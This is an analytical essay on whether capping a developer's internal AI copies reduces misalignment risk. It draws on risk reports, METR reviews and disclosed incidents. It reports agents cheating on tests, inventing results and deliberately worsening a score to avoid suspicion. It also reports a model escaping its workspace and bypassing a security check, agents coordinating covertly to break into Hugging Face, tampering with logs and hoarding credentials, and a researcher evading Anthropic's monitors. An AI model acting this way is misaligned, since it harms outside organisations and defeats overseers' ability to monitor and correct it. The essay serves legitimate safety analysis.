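The engineer's argument would be strongest if the developer had published the weights, or if many groups had already stolen them. Anyone with enough computers could then run the model without supervision. If an internal copy then sent the same weights to one more server, how much risk would that add?

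Greenblatt argues that an escape would add fairly little risk. An escaped model would need money to rent computers, and it would have to earn or steal that money in competition with everyone else running the same model. If others had already taken most of the opportunities, it could not afford to run many copies of itself. He still counts the escape as a harm, because he would rather have people control the model than have it control itself. But a restriction that only prevented this escape would remove little risk.

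This holds only in quite extreme cases. Greenblatt refers to a model that is openly available or that many groups have stolen. If a single government had stolen the weights and kept them secret, there would not be many competitors, and a further leak could give the model to people who had never had it. The newly stolen weights also have to be the same as those already available. Anthropic's description of self-exfiltration includes the possibility that a model copies out another model's weights. At the engineer's company, a copy of the model on sale might have access to a more capable successor that nobody outside has used, and public access to the older weights would not make stealing the successor's weights less harmful.

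Public weights would also have little effect on the other internal pathways. An outsider with the weights still could not start jobs on the developer's cluster, change its code or write its training data. A rogue internal deployment would be almost as dangerous as before, since its danger comes from the company's chips and permissions. The developer would also still rely on the results of its own safety research. So even if everyone had the weights, the engineer could dismiss most of the added risk from self-exfiltration but little of the rest.

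Her real situation is much less extreme, because the company sells access and keeps the weights. The harm from a theft of the weights would depend on what the escaped model could do. Anthropic rated the limited harm from self-exfiltration as a moderate reason for reassurance about Mythos Preview. The company thought the model would struggle to support itself and stay hidden, and that catching an attempted escape might reduce risk more than a successful one would increase it. Mowshowitz rejects the company's later version of this argument. He sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic keeps for its own use, would be less than quite bad.

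Mowshowitz's position becomes the stronger one as models improve, because reassurance based on what a model can't do will not last through many more releases. In February, Anthropic listed Opus 4.6's weak ability to fund and run itself as a separate, minor reason for reassurance. By April it had dropped that reason from the list, although it still thought sustained independent operation was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities.

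### Research influence without infrastructure access

"Privileged access" covers research influence and infrastructure access, which the safety team could grant separately. A copy of the model has research influence if people will rely on its results or if its output will help to train the next model. It has infrastructure access if it can change the company's code, start jobs on its clusters or reach its weights. Self-exfiltration, rogue internal deployment and code backdoors all require infrastructure access. Sandbagging requires only research influence, and so does targeted undermining when a model falsifies its own experiment. Data poisoning can happen through either, since a model might tamper with a data pipeline or hand over bad examples that it was asked to write.

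A copy of a model doing alignment research can greatly influence that research without any access to infrastructure. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's experiment worked in isolated workspaces, yet staff applied their best method to the training of Claude Sonnet 4. A subtly harmful method could have entered training the same way.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe another example, a simulation in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. To do this, a model doesn't need control of a cluster, only the job of labelling and someone who will act on the labels. The scenarios were artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in real work, but an alignment team might well give a model a similar job.

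A copy's influence depends on what people do with its output. A list of suggested experiments has little effect until a researcher chooses one, but a report that a new safety test works could have a large effect if the company adopts the test without repeating the analysis. In February, Anthropic listed developments that would cast doubt on its own risk assessment, including the model doing nearly all of the important work in a critical safety or security function while no human expert regularly looked closely enough to spot serious problems. A copy in that position would have enormous influence even if it could only edit a text file.

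Harm from infrastructure access can come much faster. Greenblatt expects that a model could break an important security rule in a few actions, perhaps within one session, whereas sabotaging research mostly requires it to behave badly many times. Similarly, the evidence in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report gave strong reassurance about harms that would take long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less about harms that could follow from a one-off action. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, but a bad batch of training data does nothing until someone trains a model on it, so staff have time to find it.

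Some research outputs are exceptions because a single false result could do lasting damage, for example when one safety test decides whether a company releases a model. Greenblatt thinks such outputs are rare and fairly easy to identify, so people can check them with special care. Under the safety team's plan, a person reads every result before the next experiment begins. This would help only if that person could tell a sound result from a false one. Expert judgment matters most when suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results, and Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model does these tasks than when it writes code.

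The safety team could withhold infrastructure access from its dozen copies and still get useful research from them. This would close those copies' routes to backdoors, theft of the weights and rogue deployment. But the company's programmers would keep using the same model all day to write its software, with some of the permissions that the alignment copies lacked. For these three pathways, the engineer would have a stronger argument if she pointed to her colleagues' copies rather than the millions that customers run.

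## What public use already exposes and what it shows about the model

Customers' copies of a model cannot reach the developer's training runs, but they can do plenty of harm elsewhere. Limiting the alignment project would not prevent that harm, so it doesn't affect the comparison between a restricted and an unrestricted project. The record of public use, which provides most of the experience anyone has with the model, could help the engineer more. If millions of people have used the model without a disaster, perhaps the internal copies are safe too.

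### Harms that internal limits cannot touch

Criminals and spies use commercial models through ordinary or stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents.

In one case, an operator whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies and companies in the military drone industry. The operator used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

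Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate broke into a software company and through it took data from about 200 of the company's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers also stole victims' access to AI services. They used one stolen key, the code that lets a program send requests to a model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

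These cases do not show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found and could not include operations it had missed. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, the company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards but had also been available for less time.

An AI agent can cause harm even when its user has no malicious intent. A customer might ask an agent to tidy a database and lose records because the agent misjudged which ones were out of date. Anthropic's misuse report does not count accidents like this. In a more extreme case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times on several models in July 2026. It removed the usual safeguards and allowed internet access. According to a security blogger's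 commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models acted against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to slip harmful code into a public software project.

Ordinary customers' agents would rarely work under such conditions, so the rate of ten runs in 122 doesn't measure how often they go wrong. But the people at risk took no part in the test, and capping Anthropic's research copies of the model would not have protected them.

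Customers that are rival AI developers or governments can also give the model important work, and the last two of Anthropic's eight pathways cover these cases. In February, Anthropic expected both to use Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that it knew less about outside use of its models than about its own. It relied partly on these customers to notice suspicious reasoning or clumsy actions. Anthropic ran a few light tests and found no reason to expect important changes in behaviour when a model worked for a rival, although its models tended to express a more positive view of Anthropic than of other developers.

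Realistic tests are harder to build for government use because Anthropic sees little of what governments do with its models. Testing is especially hard for hidden behaviour that an adversary might have planted in training. Anthropic also supplies governments with lightly retrained versions, so evidence from ordinary customers' use may not fully apply to those versions.

A company worried about any of these harms needs measures aimed at customers, such as filters, identity checks or a later release.

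### How Anthropic weighs external use

Anthropic's risk reports have treated external use in different ways. The February report briefly assessed use by rivals and governments but focused on Anthropic's own use of Opus 4.6. The April update on Claude Mythos Preview left out external risk pathways because so few outsiders had the model, so we can't infer from that decision how much risk comes from a model that millions of people use.

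The August report comes closer to the engineer's question. In its Claim 5.4, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". The claim covers external use in general, but only harm caused by misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or by context-dependent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. It does not cover misuse or an undiscovered fault that affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, which Anthropic considers separately.

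The wording is less reassuring about what would happen after an attempt. Anthropic thinks it is "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from most internal threats, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from external use. It therefore expects less danger from external use, but is also less confident that anyone would contain it.

One published summary of the report gives Anthropic's reasons as the lower volume of external use and its more conservative character. Lower volume is plausible despite Anthropic's many customers, because the main argument concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, neither of which was on general sale. That reason would not apply to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, or to the model at the engineer's company. The second reason might still apply, since most customers give a model less power over important systems than its developer does.

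METR, the testing organisation, reviewed this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore could not independently check how customers use the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

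If Anthropic's judgment also holds for a model on general sale, internal use would account for more of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment than external use, even though fewer copies run internally. The engineer could not then dismiss internal use as a small addition to the external risk.

### The argument from a clean record

The engineer could reply that public use has tested the model more thoroughly than any laboratory could. Anthropic similarly argues that the lack of warning signs from its earlier models is evidence that its training tends not to produce dangerous goals.

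The argument's premise is that a model with such a goal would have had many chances to act on it in ordinary use, some with high stakes. Anthropic also believes that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have reliably hidden a consistent goal across so many uses.

When Anthropic made this argument in February, it stressed how widely customers had used its models. In April it stressed instead that those models were too poor at concealment to keep a goal hidden. The April version is more careful, because even very wide use might not expose a model that conceals its aims well. But it may not hold for later models, which could be better at concealment. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was already better than its predecessors at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning.

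Anthropic acknowledges that the argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It applies only if the earlier model had similar training and is not dramatically less capable than the new one. Tampering with the training data could make the earlier model's behavior a poor guide to the new one's. A model might also behave well for many months after its release to avoid discovery. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model at or below the level of Opus 4.6 would do this without some clumsier failure happening first.

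Warning signs are also useful only if they reach someone who can recognise them. In February, Anthropic did not monitor customers' use for sabotage. It depended on users and outside researchers to report problems, and it also learns of strange behaviour from emails, social media and ratings in its apps. Customers are likely to complain if an agent deletes their files, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent has deliberately chosen a poor experiment, because an honest agent might have chosen it too.

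A company can miss serious events even when it searches its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan overlooked some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

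The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The test had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so the incident is not clear evidence of a hidden goal. But Anthropic did not yet know about it when it wrote its February and April reports, which contain arguments based on the absence of warning signs. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it thinks, because it discovered the unintended internet access only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

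Anthropic had kept those transcripts, but some customers have agreements under which it keeps none of their data, so it cannot search their past conversations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it caught several attacks on customers' systems only by looking across many requests over time.

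### What a million uses can rule out

Suppose that a model fails with the same probability, *p*, each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent, so a failure in one does not make a failure in another more or less likely. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is approximately:

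*p* = 3/*n*

After *n* similar, independent uses without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After a million uses without a failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate is three per million. At that rate, a million uses would produce three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%.

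A lack of reported faults in public use is good evidence against a common fault. If a model deceived its users in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a million conversations would contain about 100 deceptions, and someone would probably notice. A lack of reports is weaker evidence against a rare fault. Inside Anthropic, monitors found that Mythos Preview lied about a forbidden shortcut, or tried to make one harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million responses. At two per million, there is about a 14% chance that a million responses would contain no such case.

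If the limit of three per million applied to the alignment project, the engineer would have a very strong case. Suppose each of the dozen copies ran five experiments a day for 100 days, or 6,000 experiments. The chance of even one failure would be less than 2%.

But the calculation requires uses that resemble the research, and customers' work mostly does not. A customer's copy might draft a contract or fix a website, while a research copy might interpret a test that decides whether the next model is safe. The research copy has different tools, its mistakes matter more, and it may have a chance to do lasting damage that looks like an honest error. If only one customer use in 100,000 were comparable, a million uses would include ten relevant ones, and ten uses without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

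The calculation also holds only if someone checks each use for failures. Anthropic does not check all of even its internal use. Mowshowitz quotes its description of a monitor that covered 0.2% of some internal traffic. At that rate, 2,000 of a million uses would be checked. The table shows how much these conditions matter, assuming that a check always detects a failure.

| A million uses without a known failure | Uses that count | Highest failure rate consistent with the record |
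|---|---|---|
| All resemble the research, and someone checks them all | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| All resemble the research, but someone checks only 0.2% | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Someone checks them all, but only 1 in 100,000 resembles the research | 10 | 26% |
| None resembles the research | 0 | No limit |

Uses of the same model are not fully independent. A thousand nearly identical requests to the same weights may be little more informative than one. Many copies can also fail at once, for example when a company changes the standing instructions they all share.

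A scheming model would make the calculation even less useful, because it would choose when to fail. Mowshowitz expects a model to try a harmful strategy if it might work and seems worth the risk, or if the model is too weak to see that it won't work. A capable model could therefore behave well through millions of customer tasks where it had nothing to gain from misbehaving, then misbehave when it had a real opportunity.

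Anthropic's partial answer is that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, giving monitors another chance to catch it. Suppose a model attacks with the same probability at each of many good opportunities, and each decision is independent. The chance of exactly one attack is then at most about 37%, whatever that probability is. In the remaining cases, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

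The 63% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the cases in which the model never attacks. Under the same assumptions, a model that has attacked once has only about a 42% chance of having attacked again. That chance would be higher for a more aggressive model and lower for a more patient one. Anthropic also excludes from its argument attacks that discourage further attempts by changing the model's weights or instructions. It applies the argument to its own monitored use of the model, so the argument is less reassuring about customers' copies.

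Many customers have used the same model to write ordinary code, so their experience is relevant to a research copy that does similar work in a sealed workspace. It is much less relevant to a copy that edits training data or judges a safety test.

### When a model's aims change after release

A clean record is also less reassuring if a model's aims can change while people are using it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could pass its tests honestly and develop dangerous aims later. An unusual input, such as a very ambitious real-world task, might trigger the change. If such triggers were rare, tests before release might never include one.

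The new aim could then spread to other copies. A copy with a long-term goal would have a reason to recruit others, since more copies would make success more likely. It might leave messages in shared code or alter the memory files and instructions that other copies read. The aim could also spread without a plan, because models tend to continue behaviour they see in the text they read.

Redwood Research cites xAI's chatbot Grok as a real example of an unwanted trait spreading after release. For a time, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That behaviour was easy to notice, but a model with a serious long-term aim might be much harder to detect.

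Redwood Research considers this kind of spread the most plausible near-term way for AI to start working consistently against its developer. A model that starts with good aims does not have to deceive its testers, so this route may require less skill than hiding a bad aim throughout training. Redwood Research still thinks the danger is quite unlikely with current models, because they are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expects those weaknesses to fade.

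If this is right, customers' good experience last month is weaker evidence about what will happen next month. One copy's behaviour can influence another's, so their uses are not independent. The next model may also be the first that is able to spread an aim between copies, in which case the record of earlier models would contain no attempts to learn from. And copies may try to spread an aim mainly when they have a good opportunity, so a lack of earlier attempts would be only slightly reassuring.

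Anthropic has given several reasons to think that spread would be difficult inside the company. Copies would have to communicate mostly through text, such as code and internal messages, which automated monitors or employees may read. Recent models struggle to encode complex messages in a way that monitors cannot decipher. Anthropic thinks somebody would probably come across a large piece of suspicious information if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days. The first attempt might also fail, or make the affected copies behave so oddly that staff noticed.

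Anthropic acknowledges that a harmful plan could instead spread through outside channels, such as agents talking to one another on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. It judged this risk low for Mythos Preview, partly because few people were using the model. That reason would not apply at the engineer's company, whose model has millions of customers. Anthropic also argues that the same internal safeguards would apply to a plan whether it began inside the company or came back in from outside. It admits that copies of the model might use unmonitored channels to work out how to avoid those safeguards, but it thought this would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually showed.

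Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other forms of agent use inside the company, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This should make internal spread easier to catch, but the added monitoring does not cover conversations between customers' agents.

Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's analysis of spread between copies is largely good and agrees that the risk from Mythos Preview was low. It found no comparable discussion in the reports it examined from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. But it criticises Anthropic for leaving spread out of its overall assessment and recommends adding it as a separate risk pathway. Anthropic's August report lists the same eight pathways as before, which do not include spread.

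The engineer could also argue from the possibility that a dangerous aim spreads between copies. Millions of customers' copies encounter far more strange inputs than a dozen research copies do, so such an aim might well appear outside the company first, and limits on the alignment project would not prevent that. The limits could affect whether the aim reached the research copies, which depends largely on what those copies read. Research copies that browse the open web or import outside code could pick up material left there by customers' agents. Sealed workspaces would reduce this exposure, although the dozen copies could still influence one another through shared notes.

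## What has been observed when models work inside AI companies

A model's permissions and its record with customers can only suggest how it would behave inside the company that built it. During 2026, outside testers examined several AI companies from the inside, and OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own models going wrong. The engineer and the safety team can therefore cite real events, although many involved models that customers never had access to.

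### METR's study of four companies

The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they had in-house between 16 February and 16 March. METR could also read the models' raw reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem, and received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. It assessed each company as a whole instead of testing one model at the time of its release. This suits the engineer's question because the company decides what a model can access and who monitors it.

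METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment. It considered whether the agents were able to do it (means), whether they might try (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would fail to stop them (opportunity).

When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. In an example from *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a METR researcher compiled 32 plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. The best models inside Anthropic did little better than guessing at which plans were effective.

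Most of the evidence about motive concerned cheating. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR made the task hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their own tests. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, because models cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or leaving their test environments. Some models hid what they had done. One that had obtained the answer key made its answer slightly worse because it reasoned that a perfect score might look suspicious.

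A model whose only goal is to finish its task may still have a reason to start a rogue deployment. Tasks usually have a limit on computing power, and a model that exceeded it would be more likely to succeed. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model through an account, but the account had no credit left. It noticed that the scoring covered only the result, so it found a free service online and used a different model. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

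To test how much opportunity a misaligned model would have to cause harm, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile version of Claude. He got past the company's monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as people find them. He thought a misaligned model could well get away with any one harmful action, but would need many to achieve anything important. He expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most, and undo most of the damage. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his planning notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. He was also a much better strategist than the models, which did very badly when he tried to teach them some of his techniques.

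METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. One weakness at Anthropic might have given a model enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. But the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. Stealing the weights would have been even harder at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve access to them.

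This conclusion applies mainly to agents that work with an employee's permissions, so it gives the safety team more reason to worry about the programmers' copies than about a dozen copies in sealed workspaces.

The companies took part on terms that could have softened the findings. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so the public might never have learned if one left because it disliked the results. They could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some supporting details without noting the omission. METR depends on good relations with these companies and acknowledges that this affected its judgment. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided drawing attention to differences between companies, and sometimes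 left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The report is probably more reliable about the problems it describes than about whether worse ones exist.

It is also going out of date quickly, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and has since studied single companies in more depth. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, although the researchers have not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI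 monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI automating research.

### OpenAI's long-running model

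An unreleased OpenAI model is a closer parallel to the safety team's proposal, because OpenAI limited its use and monitored it. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

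In one test, the model looked for a quicker way to train a small language model, which is much like the work an alignment copy might do, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's public rules asked entrants to post on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the public rules, got out of its restricted workspace and published its method. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not take the information back. Although it quickly withdrew the entry, other entrants had already seen it, and a series of later records built on it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the withdrawn entry.

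On another task, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It told the user what it was doing and why, which a scheming model would have had reason to hide. Its private reasoning matched its explanation to the user.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable by itself. The company paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to do this better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

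OpenAI tested these changes by putting the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into computers that other employees were using, and failed. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get past the safeguards.

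The episode supports the safety team in one important respect. OpenAI says it could find the problems, stop the model and repair it because the deployment was limited and monitored. People have less to review when there are fewer sessions, and pausing a model is presumably easier when few employees depend on it. But the limits did not prevent the failures, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of small scale from that of monitoring. OpenAI does not report how many copies of the model it ran or compare the deployment with a wider one. The evidence that the repairs worked also comes only from OpenAI.

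The engineer could point out that no customer had this model. If millions of people had been using it, some of them would probably have run into the same failures, perhaps before OpenAI's staff did. Pausing it inside the company would also have left the customers' copies running. The case shows that a small trial is valuable before a model is widely used, but not how much one adds afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

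A larger and less closely watched use of models at OpenAI went much worse. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to an internal test of their hacking abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion. A version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer hacking requests also took part.

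OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks in isolated workspaces. According to OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, then shared what they learned. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

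*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt took part in an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI thinks that by sharing discoveries, the agents could do far more than any one of them could have done alone. The safety team usually stresses limiting access over limiting the number of copies, but a cap on copies may do more good if the copies find a way to cooperate.

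Most of the agents' conduct looks like an extreme determination to finish a task. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already cheated their way to the right answer, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had reached it. They spent days looking for a way to pass that check, but OpenAI's version of the program had no such check.

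Over-eagerness does not explain everything the agents did. Some stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The outside investigators also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. One agent hesitated because it thought an attack would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others read the same messages, decided the activity was wrong and refused to join. The agents sought power over other people's computers as a step towards passing a test, and Hugging Face suffered the intrusion whatever their reasons, but none of this is evidence of a settled plan to seize power.

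OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. The agents sent their first message on 12 May, during an earlier training run, and in late May one internal team noticed some of the messages, along with forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were. Staff repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI discovered what was happening after an alert on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had found and stopped the activity on its own systems and announced the breach.

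OpenAI had monitoring software that could have caught the problem sooner, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or training. It also locked away the research model's weights and paused part of its training, which set back the company's research somewhat.

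This shows the risk in the safety team's plan of relying on sealed workspaces. OpenAI had tested and validated its workspaces, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Ordinary alignment research would give a model less reason to look for such flaws than a hacking test does, and the safety team would also have a person read each result before the next experiment. That review might not help if a copy of the model did something harmful during the experiment and left it out of its report.

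OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, confined it to one week of a two-month episode, and let three researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers used AI models to help analyse the episode, and METR's chief scientist said these models were often swayed by the agents' justifications. A company that relies on AI to review the work of the model copies doing its research may have the same problem.

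Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that both of the cases OpenAI disclosed in July involved versions unavailable to the public. In the Hugging Face case, the difference was large. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The same weights can therefore seem safe to customers and behave much worse in a laboratory, which weakens the engineer's argument from public experience. It also suggests that a company could remove a good deal of danger without running fewer internal copies, by giving them the protections that customers' copies already have.

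### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic's published estimates of misalignment risk rose in small steps during 2026. In February, Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, it raised its overall estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

The August change followed the cybersecurity tests that were meant to be simulated, but in which a configuration error let Claude break into real organisations' systems. The same outside partner built the tests behind all four known incidents. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, as is usual in such tests.

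People have disagreed about how much these incidents reveal about the model's goals. Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz discusses. The error explains how Claude reached real systems, but it remains unclear whether a more careful model would have noticed that they were real and stopped.

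The higher rating gives the safety team limited support, because it mainly reflects Anthropic's uncertainty and covers total risk, not just the part that a limit on alignment research would remove. The incidents also did not depend on access to Anthropic's training runs or weights. Claude attacked outside organisations, as a customer's copy might if its safeguards failed. In this case, the developer had supplied a version without those safeguards and a test that encouraged it to hack.

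Anthropic is also uncertain about its unreleased Model 2. Axios quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities. A company in that position has to learn more from watching a model at work, so it is more important to start with a use that people can follow.

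### Opus 4.6, inside and outside Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.6 is a better test of the engineer's argument because Anthropic both used it internally and sold it to the public. During internal pilot use, the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital keys that let a program into an account or system. In rare cases, to complete a task, it sent emails without permission. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to reach its objective by any means, and thought that better instructions could correct it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

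Customers' copies could have the same habit. It might be a nuisance in a customer's office but could become a serious security problem in Anthropic's network, where the keys may give access to more important systems.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the chance of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misalignment. A model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and METR thought this might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

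METR, an outside reviewer with access to Anthropic's unredacted report, then made almost the same argument as the engineer. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. METR gave this evidence limited weight, as one of several reasons for confidence in a model that also worked inside the company, and did not suggest that the lack of public incidents made internal safeguards unnecessary.

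The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 shows why that caution was sensible. While METR was counting uneventful weeks of public use in the model's favour, the record of that break-in was sitting unnoticed in Anthropic's test transcripts. The public record was accurate about how the released model treated its customers, but it contained little about how the model would behave under the conditions its developer had created.

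## How much risk fewer internal copies would remove

Nobody knows the true probabilities in this dispute, but arithmetic can still settle part of it. Let *E* be the expected harm from external use of the model. Let *I*(*n*, *a*) be the expected harm from internal use, which depends on the number of copies, *n*, and on what they can access, *a*. Then:

total risk = *E* + *I*(*n*, *a*)

Suppose a restriction changes the number of copies from *n*₀ to *n*₁ and their access from *a*₀ to *a*₁. The risk it removes is:

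[*E* + *I*(*n*₀, *a*₀)] − [*E* + *I*(*n*₁, *a*₁)] = *I*(*n*₀, *a*₀) − *I*(*n*₁, *a*₁)

The external part cancels, however large it is, as long as the restriction leaves customers' use of the model as it was.

### Amounts and percentages

If external use causes 10 units of expected harm and internal use causes 1, a restriction that cuts the internal harm by 80% prevents 0.8 units. That lowers the total from 11 to 10.2, or by about 7%. The same 0.8 units would be about 0.8% of the total if external use caused 100 units, and 80% if there were no external use.

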